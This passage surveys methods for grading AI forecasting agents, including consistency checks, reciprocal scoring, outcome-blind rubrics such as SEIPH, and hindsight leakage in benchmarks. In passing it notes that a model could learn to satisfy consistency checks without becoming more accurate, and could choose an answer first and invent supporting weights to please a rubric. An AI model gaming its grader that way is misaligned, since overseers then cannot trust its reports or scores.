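Some forecasts can be partly checked before the final outcome is known. The February test settles a subquestion about the launch, so a grader can score the model's forecast of the test without waiting for the flight. Lee and colleagues recommend using such subquestions as an extra training signal, for example by asking who will lead the October polls as well as who will win the election. The answers come sooner, but each is still a single noisy outcome. A grader who writes the subquestions after the final outcome is known will also tend to choose the ones that turned out to matter.

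Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, use the model's own earlier attempts instead. Their agent, Milkyway, returns to the same question several times before it resolves:

1. On each visit, the agent searches for evidence, makes a forecast and leaves a note in a fixed format, with its reasons, its sources and anything it couldn't settle.
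2. An editing step compares the notes and looks for things the earlier visits missed.
3. The editor may add or change a few short instructions about what to track, how to check evidence and when to stay uncertain. It may not store answers or facts about the event.
4. The agent reads these instructions on its next visit.

Asking again later should also improve forecasts, because more news is available. Wei and colleagues therefore compared Milkyway with a version that kept no memory and, for GPT-5.4, with one that kept free-form notes. All versions had the same questions, tools and budgets. The table shows how much each version's score improved between four days and one day before resolution.

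| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 3.7 | not tested | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 4.5 | not tested | 15.5 |

Milkyway gained between 9 and 13 points more than the version with no memory. This is encouraging, but the samples are small. The three tests from 6 May also appear to use the same 28 questions, so they aren't independent. In a larger comparison on 216 questions, Milkyway scored 69.1 and the best competing agent scored 66.3.

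Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei. The correct answer was 4.48. On its first visit, the agent used the wrong statistic and answered 35.20. It ended at 5.24, after the editor had told it which page to check, while the other two versions ended at about 27. But the agent had already reached 5.46 on its second visit, and the design didn't let it receive instructions until the third. The instructions may have kept the agent on the right statistic, but they can't have led it there.

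Hebei was easy to diagnose because the first answer was plainly a mistake. But a large change in a forecast doesn't always mean the earlier forecast was wrong. A forecaster could correctly put the probability of a launch at 0.7 in December, then correctly lower it to 0.4 after a bad test. An editor that treats every such change as a sign of a missed clue will make the same error as Nakayashiki's models, which drew lessons from chance failures.

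### Consistency checks

A model that gives a launch a 70% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of not succeeding has made a mistake, and a grader can see this immediately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test with ten rules. The main ones are:

- An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1.
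- Two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two.
- The probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both.
- The probability of P equals its average over whether Q happens, weighted by the probability of Q.

The last rule, called expected evidence, is the launch formula again. Suppose Model B gives a good test a probability of 0.75, and gives the launch a probability of 0.8 after a good test and 0.4 after a bad one. These answers imply a probability of 0.7 for the launch, so Model B's answer of 0.9 breaks the rule.

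Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In their setup, a trader who moves a probability from f to g receives ln(g/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − g)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, the best guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

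With probabilities of 0.7 for success and 0.6 for failure, the trader makes about $0.095 by moving them to 0.555 and 0.445. If the launch succeeds, the trader loses $0.232 on the first question and gains $0.327 on the second. If it fails, the trader gains $0.394 on the first and loses $0.299 on the second. The profit is the same either way, so the trader doesn't need to know how likely the launch is to succeed.

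Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

Models from 2024 often failed by this standard. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs built from forecasting-site questions and 52% of those built from news articles.

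### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average consistency violation with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
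| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability rule looks useful on both sets. Some of the other rules may be nearly useless, and the correlation for the negation rule changes sign between the sets. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error one might expect in the forecasts, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

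The first comparison had only 14 forecasters and the second had 12. They weren't independent, since several used the same model with different instructions. Even if they had been, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the one around 0.49 would include zero. Better models also tend to do better across tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the results for the ten rules.

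These correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a model's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. A grader would need to know that to judge a single trace by its consistency.

Consistency checks are most useful for distant questions, because they can be run before anyone can calculate a Brier score. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 checks from them. GPT-4o, reasoning before it answered, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional-probability checks. The evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024, so the link may not hold over several years.

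### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks. It fails others, since two events and their combination can't all have a 50% chance if each is also 50% likely given the other. But a forecaster can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose Model B believes the press release completely. It gives the good test a 0.9 chance, and the launch 0.95 after a good test and 0.45 after a bad one. Then

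0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9,

so its answer of 0.9 is perfectly consistent with its other answers. The checks test whether a set of probabilities could describe some possible world, and the world in the press release is possible.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its original answer with the trader's corrected probability. The Brier score without correction was 0.185.

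Enforcing the rewording rule improved the score to 0.174–0.176, and enforcing expected evidence improved it to 0.171–0.173. Enforcing the negation rule worsened it to 0.201–0.204. Four rounds of negation correction reduced failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%, but failures on a check about two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

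The gains may not have much to do with consistency either. Correcting two wordings of a question amounts to averaging the model's two answers, which removes some random error even when the reasoning is no better. The negation correction also averages two answers, so its loss may have come from GPT-4o-mini being worse at answering the negated questions, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

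Consistency would be an even riskier training target because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model could learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions will never have an observable outcome. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of the effects of a policy that a government considers but doesn't adopt. In other cases, one possible outcome would make the reward meaningless. An adviser who gets paid only if the firm survives the quarter does best by reporting zero risk of bankruptcy, and the same problem arises with forecasts of global catastrophe.

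Ordinary scoring still works if the grader can check only a few answers. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still gives people an incentive to answer honestly when their answers only might be checked. For example, someone forecasting whether ten studies will replicate should answer all ten honestly if researchers will repeat one of them and the forecaster doesn't know which.

When no check is possible, a grader can compare forecasters with each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following:

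1. Divide the forecasters at random into groups.
2. Ask everyone for a forecast and take the median in each group.
3. Reward each group according to how close its median is to that of another group.

A group scores best by predicting the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might lead to honest answers because, if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to converge on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is.

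Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the incentive with 1,284 people recruited online, who each worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group was rewarded based on the actual outcomes, another was rewarded for matching other forecasters, and a control group had neither incentive. Both reward schemes produced more accurate forecasts than the control. According to Lehmann, the group rewarded for matching was slightly less accurate than the group rewarded on outcomes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two rewarded groups spent about the same time and consulted about as many sources.

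However, the test was easier than the full method because participants had to match a separate team of superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, instead of another group like their own. As Lehmann points out, they had good reason to think that this team would be close to the truth. In a second study, two experienced teams estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can say whether they were right.

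### Private information, collusion and shared errors

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters little reason to reveal what only they know. Suppose someone has heard from an engineer that the rocket has a fault, and privately gives the launch a 0.4 chance. If they expect the other group to say 0.7, their best answer is also 0.7. Lehmann describes the same problem in an image-labelling game, where a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx".

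Forecasters can also agree on an answer without trying to be accurate. Lehmann describes an experiment on a related method, peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. Participants paid this way played a simple game repeatedly and soon settled on untruthful reports that earned them more, while those paid a flat fee were more truthful. Collusion was unusually easy in this experiment because players could see the possible payoffs and had many rounds to learn from. Honest reports also took no effort, whereas an honest forecast can take hours of research. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and doesn't yet recommend using them, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

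Language models can produce the same failure without colluding. Copies of Model B will all read the press release and answer 0.9, so a grader that compares two groups of them will give every copy a perfect score. A copy that checked the company's record and answered 0.7 would lose marks. Using models from different developers would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Surrogate scoring rules, which *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) cites along with reciprocal scoring, try to correct for mistakes in the other forecasters' answers. The grader combines those answers into a Yes or No label and estimates how often it is wrong. In the simplest case, the label is wrong with probability e whether the true answer is Yes or No. The corrected score is then

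((1 − e) × score if the label is right − e × score if the label is wrong) / (1 − 2e).

If a forecast is 0.7 and labels are wrong 20% of the time, the corrected Brier score is −0.043 for a Yes label and 0.623 for a No label. When the true answer is Yes, the label is Yes 80% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09. This matches the ordinary Brier score for a forecast of 0.7 when the event happens. The correction is right on average but adds noise, because the two possible scores are 0.67 apart instead of 0.40.

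To use the formula, the grader needs a good estimate of e. Two sources that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, agree on 68% of questions, so a grader who observes 68% agreement can calculate the correct error rate from it. If both sources rely on the same press releases, they might agree 95% of the time and still each be wrong on 20% of questions. The same calculation would give an error rate of less than 3%, and the grader would trust the label far too much.

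When forecasters predict chance events, they will almost certainly all be wrong about some of the same ones. If everyone sensibly gives each launch a 70% chance of success, the majority label is Yes for every launch, and it is wrong for each one that fails.

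## Grading the reasoning without seeing the outcome

Market prices, consistency checks and comparisons between forecasters are ways to grade a model's answers. A grader can also read the reasoning trace and mark it directly. Knowing the result biases judges, so it helps if the grader is outcome-blind, meaning it hasn't been told how the event turned out.

### Marking steps in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 had people mark the individual steps of models' solutions to maths problems, then trained a second model to predict those marks. This second model, called a process reward model, can grade new solutions one step at a time, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out no longer earns full marks.

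Having people grade each step is expensive, so developers can estimate the grades from final answers instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have the model finish it many times, and count how many of the final answers are correct. If 14 of 16 are correct when the model continues from the third step, but only 2 of 16 when it continues from the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

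This doesn't work for a forecast of a single event, because the same outcome determines every ending's score. Suppose Model B's latest step is to treat the press release about the launch as reliable. If the rocket flies, endings that forecast 0.9 will score better than endings that forecast 0.7, and relying on the press release will look like a good step.

Marking forecasts by hand is also harder than marking maths, because an expert can usually show whether a step in a maths solution is right, while a step in a forecast can be reasonable without being provably right. For example, Model A puts the chance of a good preliminary test at 0.75. Another careful forecaster might choose 0.65 from the same record, and one test result wouldn't settle who was right. A grader can still check whether the number came from a relevant record, whether the model read that record accurately, and whether it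 used the number consistently afterwards.

### How to grade a forecast blind

An outcome-blind grading procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the date of the forecast, and limit the evidence to what anyone could have found by then.
2. Remove the outcome from everything the grader sees, including later articles.
3. Divide the trace into parts, for example one for each line of research.
4. Score each part against written criteria.
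5. Fail any part that contains a fabrication, however good the rest of it is.

Hiding the outcome from the agent takes more than a date filter on the search tool, because the outcome may also be in the model's training data. In the WORLDREASONER benchmark, Chi and colleagues hide later articles and also exclude questions that opened before the model's knowledge cut-off. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly before this exclusion and 52.7% after it.

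An LLM judge may also have learned from its training data that the rocket flew, even if the prompt leaves out the outcome. The safest solution is to grade the trace before the outcome is known.

Separate criteria are useful because a trace can pass one and fail the others. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations that two models gave for their answers about time series, without seeing the correct answers. For one of the models, TimeOmni-VL, 92.2% of explanations reached the same conclusion as the model's answer, but only 34.3% passed for valid inference and 11.2% for factual grounding.

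### The SEIPH rubric

Chai and colleagues wrote a detailed outcome-blind rubric for forecasting agents. They call it SEIPH, after its five dimensions: search, evidence, inference, probability and history.

The agent divides its trace using a "fold" tool. When the agent finishes a line of research, it writes a note containing its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence so far, a summary of its searches and a list of what to look for next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and the note. The judge scores each segment between folds separately, using only that segment and the note the agent started from.

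Each dimension has three criteria:

| Dimension | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Searches aim at facts that could change the forecast, cover the main unknowns, and stop when the results become repetitive |
| Evidence | Important claims have identifiable and authoritative sources, the evidence is current and about the right event, and reports that repeat each other count only once |
| Inference | The agent separates facts from assumptions, considers the main alternative, and explains how present evidence could lead to the future outcome |
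| Probability | The ranking of outcomes follows the evidence, the size of the probability has a basis such as a base rate or market price, and any change is in proportion to the new evidence |
| History | The note reports the evidence accurately, keeps conflicts and uncertainty, and gives the next segment what it needs in a compact form |

The judge scores every criterion 0, 1 or 2. The score for a dimension is the sum of its three marks divided by 6, and the segment's score U is the average of the five dimensions. If there is no note, the judge leaves out history and averages the other four. The reward for the segment is then

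r = U if there is no critical violation, and r = −1 if there is one.

Chai and colleagues call the second case a hard gate. Critical violations include stating fabricated or untraceable facts, distorting the evidence in a note, shifting to a different event or date, leaking the resolved outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

The judge's instructions forbid it from making its own forecast, because it might then reward agents for agreeing with it. The instructions also forbid rewarding length or the number of searches. An agent can earn full marks for leaving its probability unchanged when it finds nothing new, so it has no reason to adjust the number just to look responsive.

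### Two launch traces under the rubric

Suppose Model B's trace has one segment. It searches for the launch date, reads the press release and two news stories that repeat it, counts all three as support, and answers 0.9. Its note describes these sources accurately but mentions no doubts. Model A, as before, checks the company's record, considers both possible results of the February test, and answers 0.7. A judge might give these marks, out of 6 for each dimension:

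| Dimension | Model A | Model B | Why B loses marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5 | 2 | Never looks for past delays or the test |
| Evidence | 5 | 3 | Counts one press release three times |
| Inference | 6 | 2 | Considers no way the launch could fail |
| Probability | 6 | 3 | Has no base rate behind the 0.9 |
| History | 5 | 3 | Leaves out the uncertainty |
| Total out of 30 | 27 | 13 | |

The rewards are 27/30 = 0.90 for A and 13/30 = 0.43 for B. A gets the higher reward whatever the rocket does, whereas the Brier score would favour B seven times out of ten.

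If B's note also claimed that the preliminary test had gone well, its reward would be −1, because the test hasn't happened yet. With a gate this strict, the judge's own mistakes can greatly reduce the reward. If the judge wrongly finds a fabrication in A's segment with probability e, A's average reward is 0.90 − 1.90e, which falls to B's level when e is about 0.25.

The rubric is also too imprecise to correct the final probability well. If A had done the same research but answered 0.8, a judge would probably find that defensible too and give the same marks. Even if A had answered 0.9, it could lose only the marks for probability, a fifth of the total. Brier scores over thousands of questions would eventually reveal a habit of answering 0.1 too high, but a rubric might never do so.

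### The ideal grade for a segment

Chai and colleagues give a mathematical argument for grading segments instead of waiting for the outcome. In their analysis, the ideal grade for a segment is the difference it makes to the expected final reward:

ideal grade = expected reward after the segment − expected reward before it.

Suppose the final reward is the negative Brier score. Looking up the flight record raised Model A's expected reward from −0.25 to −0.21, so the ideal grade for the lookup is +0.04.

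A developer who waits for the flight will see a reward of −0.09 if the launch succeeds or −0.49 if it fails. Subtracting the earlier −0.25 gives the segment a credit of +0.16 or −0.24. The average credit is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, the same as the ideal grade. So the ideal grade pushes training in the same direction on average, without the noise from the launch's outcome.

A SEIPH score isn't an ideal grade in this sense, because a careful segment that only confirms what the agent already knew could earn nearly full marks without changing the expected reward. Chai and colleagues prove that imperfect grades still reduce noise if their errors are small enough, but the proof can't show that SEIPH's errors are that small.

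### Training a model on rubric grades

To test the rubric, Chai and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 4,730 segments from other traces to teach it to fold. They discarded traces with fabricated or contradictory claims but ignored whether the forecasts turned out right.

They then used reinforcement learning on 680 questions, with four attempts at each and GLM-5.2 as the judge. These questions didn't resolve until after training, so neither model could have had access to the answers. They trained DeepForecaster-GRPO with the group-based algorithm described earlier, and DeepForecaster-PPO with an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction.

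The table gives results on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and 126 questions from Polymarket. The last column shows how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench Brier | Polymarket Brier | Right, out of 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | not tested | 0.134 | 103 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 97 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 97 |
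| Qwen3.6, fine-tuned only | 0.192 | 0.162 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6, untrained, with folding | not tested | 0.193 | 90 |
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.199 | 0.153 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 88 |

DeepForecaster-PPO had the best Brier score of any agent on both sets, which is impressive for its size. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the table, so it may no longer lead.

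On Polymarket, the fold tool improved the Brier score by 0.028, fine-tuning by another 0.031, and then PPO training on the rubric by 0.015, about a fifth of the total. On ForecastBench, most of the gain came from the rubric training.

The Polymarket test has only 126 questions, too few to confirm the 0.015 gain from PPO training. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.15 on even-odds questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.013. The gain is only slightly larger than that standard error, and the 0.006 lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about half of it.

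The ForecastBench gain of 0.041 is much stronger evidence. It would be about four standard errors if the questions were independent, but some are correlated, such as those about French temperatures, so the real uncertainty is larger.

DeepForecaster-PPO was also right on all 26 Polymarket questions where it was more than 90% confident. That is encouraging, but a forecaster with a true success rate of 89% would get 26 out of 26 independent questions right about one time in 20.

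Some of the accuracy may come from market prices. Under the rubric, a market price can be the basis for a probability, and the agents sometimes looked prices up. In one example, DeepForecaster-GRPO gave a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". After finding that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the Yes price on Polymarket was high, it raised its forecast to 95%. Looking up prices is sensible research, but it means the agent's score partly measures how well traders reason. Copying the price at the deadline on every question would have scored 0.134, better than either trained model.

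More research didn't always help the trained models either. On ForecastBench, DeepForecaster-GRPO's average confidence rose from 69.8% in its first note to 74.9% in its last, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

### One grade for the whole trace

Chai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6 without folding, giving each trace a single rubric score. With PPO, accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 69.8% to 65.1%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.221 to 0.238. They conclude that grading by segment makes rubric training effective.

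The evidence for this is mixed. The fall in accuracy amounts to six questions. With GRPO, a single grade per trace raised accuracy to 73.8% and improved the Brier score to 0.162, almost as good as the 0.160 from GRPO with segments. The comparison also changes more than the grading, because the models graded once per trace started from the untrained model, while the DeepForecaster models started from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning alone produced the highest accuracy of any agent.

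A single grade could be worse for long traces. If an agent does five good pieces of research and then makes a large unsupported jump in its probability, one low grade discourages all six steps. But we can't tell from this experiment how much that matters.

### Prophet Arena's rubric and its human check

Some benchmarks use reasoning grades only to compare models, not to train them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which gives every model the same articles and market prices, so its grades, unlike SEIPH's, don't depend on how well a model searches.

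Claude Sonnet 4 scored each trace from 1 to 5 on its use of sources, extraction of evidence, combination of evidence, treatment of uncertainty, and the link from reasoning to probability. None of the criteria refers to the outcome. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.68. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed most in how they combined evidence from the same material, where GPT-5 scored 0.95 higher, compared with only 0.12 higher on use of sources.

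The standard for full marks favours explicit calculation. A trace needs to give numerical weights when it combines evidence, and a reader should be able to derive the final probability mathematically. An experienced forecaster who weighs the evidence well in words would lose marks. A model could choose its answer first and invent suitable weights afterwards.

The traces may not show how the models reached their forecasts. When Yang and colleagues prompted the models to explain their forecasts in detail, the models' Brier scores changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. They suggest the prompt mostly produces a structured summary of the forecast.

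To check the judge, people scored 170 of the traces with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had scored them. Human and judge scores differed by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% of human scores were within one point of the judge's.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because scores on a five-point scale tend to bunch together. If every human score were a 3 or a 4, a judge that picked 3 or 4 at random would be off by only 0.5 on average and never by more than a point. The real scores were more spread out, so the judge probably did better than chance. But a small average difference doesn't show that it could tell a good trace from a slightly better one.

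### Grading only the most confident traces

A model can produce many different traces for one question, and a grader has to decide which of them to count. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, argue that an average over all traces gives too much weight to reasoning that a deployed system would rarely use. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 16 traces for each problem.
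2. In each trace, find the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and average those probabilities. This is the trace's confidence.
3. Pool the traces from all the problems in a benchmark and keep the most confident 10%.
4. Have an LLM judge score a sample of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy.
5. For each trace, subtract 1 from each of the four scores, add up the results and divide by 16. Then average over the traces.

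A trace with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 5 gets (3 + 3 + 2 + 4)/16 = 0.75, which Pathak and colleagues report as 75 out of 100.

Nine open models were tested on maths, science and commonsense questions. On one set of maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Qwen2.5-Math both answered 63.6% correctly, but their filtered reasoning scores were 94.0 and 77.5 respectively.

Phi-4-Reasoning's reasoning score depended on the filter. Averaged over six benchmarks, it was 81.5 when the grader kept the most confident half of the model's traces, but only 69.7 when the grader kept the most confident tenth. Traces in that top tenth had the right answer 79.3% of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the lower reasoning score.

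The judge sees the correct answer, so the method isn't outcome-blind. In maths, the answer key can help the judge find a mistake, but for the launch, providing the answer would mean telling the judge whether the rocket flew. The filter would also need care in forecasting, because a model's confidence in the words of its trace is different from its confidence in the event. Model B could summarise the press release fluently, and Model A could have high confidence that the right answer is 0.7.

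Pathak and colleagues also compared their judge's grades with those of a process reward model. The correlation was only 0.15 across all traces, but 0.78 among the confident ones. Two reasonable-looking ways of grading the same reasoning can therefore agree only weakly, even in mathematics.

### How the outcome gets back in

A grader that doesn't see the outcome can still use it indirectly if the reference material was written after the event. WORLDREASONER, for example, grades the agent's reasoning against a graph of causes that a language model builds once the result is known.

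The grade is called key-event recall. Chi and colleagues take the five events in the reference graph with the largest estimated impact on the outcome and count how many appear in the agent's own graph with a similar description and a date within seven days. Agents with search and graph tools recovered 9.8% of these events when forecasting from the middle of a question's time window and 14.4% when forecasting one day before the question resolved.

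Suppose the launch fails in April because of a faulty valve that nobody knew about in December. The valve failure will be a key event, and Model A will lose marks for leaving it out. If the launch had succeeded, the key events might have been a good test in February and a flight licence in March, which Model A could have anticipated. The same December reasoning would have earned a better grade.

With both tools, agents recovered 10.8% of key events when their forecasts were right and 8.0% when they were wrong. Attention may partly explain the difference. When a forecast is wrong, the events that mattered mostly pointed the other way, and the agent probably gave them less attention.

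The references also contain mistakes. Human annotators checked 492 of the events, accepted 68.3%, and found factual errors in 23.0%. The most common error was a source that didn't support the event.

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight more openly. The benchmark covers time series such as solar power, retail sales and share prices. To produce a reference trace, a group of agents searches for events in both the past and the period to be forecast, writes several explanations, and turns each into a numerical forecast. The system compares these forecasts with the actual values and keeps the best. If that forecast doesn't beat one that simply repeats the last seasonal cycle, another agent diagnoses the error and tells the agent writing the explanations which assumptions to adjust. This continues for up to three rounds, and only traces that beat the simple forecast enter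 the benchmark.

An LLM judge then compares other models' reasoning with these references on four points: relevance to the domain, correctness of the forecast, relevance of the events, and whether the numbers follow from the reasoning. Ahamed and colleagues argue that using future events keeps the references factually correct. A reference written without knowledge of an earnings report, for instance, might describe a jump in the share price as noise. That is a good argument if the aim is to explain the jump, but a forecaster shouldn't lose marks for failing to mention a report that nobody had seen.

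Choosing the explanation with the most accurate forecast also rewards lucky guesses. Ahamed and colleagues found that giving models the reference traces raised the share of solar forecasts that beat the simple method from 30.7% to 70.4%. They took this as evidence that the reasoning was good. But a trace written with knowledge of future events, and chosen because its forecast was accurate, could improve forecasts even if its reasoning was bad.

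The outcome's influence is hardest to notice when it shapes the direction of the argument without appearing in the text. In *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write reasoning traces to train a new forecasting model. The traces covered 5,067 forecasting examples, such as electricity demand after a heatwave alert. Claude was given the future values and told not to cite them. Each trace ends by stating when the event will have an effect and in which direction, and this statement matches what happened.

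Two people then reviewed 1,000 traces from the full dataset, which also includes questions about existing data. A trace failed if it contradicted the data, the context or the final answer, or if it contained a factual error. In the forecasting examples, agreeing with the final answer largely means agreeing with what later happened. If demand had unexpectedly fallen after the heatwave alert, a trace that sensibly predicted a rise would have contradicted the answer.

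On average, 97.7% of the forecasting traces passed, compared with 93.3% of the traces about existing data. Predicting the future is probably not easier to reason about than describing the past, so hindsight may have made the forecasting traces look unusually sound. The reviewers agreed on 96.6% of traces, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each passed 97.7% of traces at random would agree 95.5% of the time.

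## Whether reasoning grades predict accuracy

Two reviewers can agree that a reasoning trace is sound when it only looks sound. To test whether reasoning grades measure anything useful, a grader can collect many graded forecasts, wait for the events to resolve, and check whether the forecasts with better grades were more accurate. One outcome can't settle this, but over thousands of forecasts, grades that measure sound reasoning should correlate with accuracy.

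### Sixty patterns in written rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, ran this test on human forecasts. The data came from a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. Forecasters could add a written rationale. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question, provided it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, with a median length of 35 words.

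GPT-4o scored every rationale on sixty reasoning patterns, which Karvetski and colleagues call Explanation Quality Markers. A score of 0 means no evidence of the pattern, 1 some evidence and 2 clear evidence. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, covers the use of base rates and past data, and "Simplification Bias" covers reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. The researchers predicted in advance whether each pattern would go with better or worse accuracy. The prompt gave GPT-4o the question, the probability and the rationale, but not the outcome.

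They then combined the scores into one number with LASSO, a form of regression:

composite = β₀ + β₁ × (score on pattern 1) + β₂ × (score on pattern 2) + …

LASSO chooses the weights that best predict accuracy while penalizing their total size, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ten patterns were excluded because they appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other 50, 19 received a nonzero weight in the model for single forecasts. The researchers always tested the weights on data not used to choose them.

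A forecast's accuracy was the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so higher is better. The crowd forecast was the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts. A forecaster's accuracy was an average over a whole season, adjusted for question difficulty. This average was calculated only for people with at least ten suitable rationales. The table shows how strongly three measures correlated with accuracy.

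| | 55,463 single forecasts | 1,770 forecaster seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty patterns | .19 | .51 |
| Older text analysis | .06 | .39 |
| Length (square root of word count) | below .01 | .24 |

The older text analysis combined 122 features, such as counts of emotional words and measures of how far a writer weighs different perspectives. The sixty patterns clearly did better, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance accounted for, is about 4% for single forecasts and 26% for forecasters.

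### Patterns that helped and hurt

For single forecasts, a match between the rationale and the probability had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence and confirmation bias had the largest negative weights. For forecasters, attention to timing and agreement with teammates also had positive weights. Simplification and the "inside view", which means analysing the case at hand without asking how similar cases turned out, had negative weights.

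At the forecaster level, 36 patterns correlated with accuracy at p < .001, 34 of them in the predicted direction. One exception was "Wallowing in Uncertainty", which correlated with slightly better accuracy (.12).

I wouldn't read much into individual weights, because many of the patterns overlap. For example, the pattern "Inevitable or Impossible" had a positive weight even though extreme confidence had a negative one. The weight on whether the rationale matches the forecast is easier to understand. If a rationale argues that an event is unlikely but the forecast is 90%, the forecaster may have misread the question or typed the wrong number. So some of the composite's predictive power comes from the forecast, not from the reasoning alone.

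The scores depend somewhat on the scoring method. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the correlations were .15 and .54, close to the original results. But when GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, only 60% of its scores stayed the same.

### Weak forecasters stand out more than strong ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their composite score. The lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Above that, the composite made little difference to accuracy, which improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

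Forecasters showed a milder version of the same pattern. Their accuracy rose by 0.24 across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three. A low composite is therefore a useful warning of low accuracy, but a very high composite indicates little more accuracy than a fairly high one.

This limits how much the composite can improve a crowd forecast. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on a question and kept the best 10 or 20. The crowd's average improved when they chose forecasts by each forecaster's composite for the season, but it improved little when they chose by the composite for each individual forecast.

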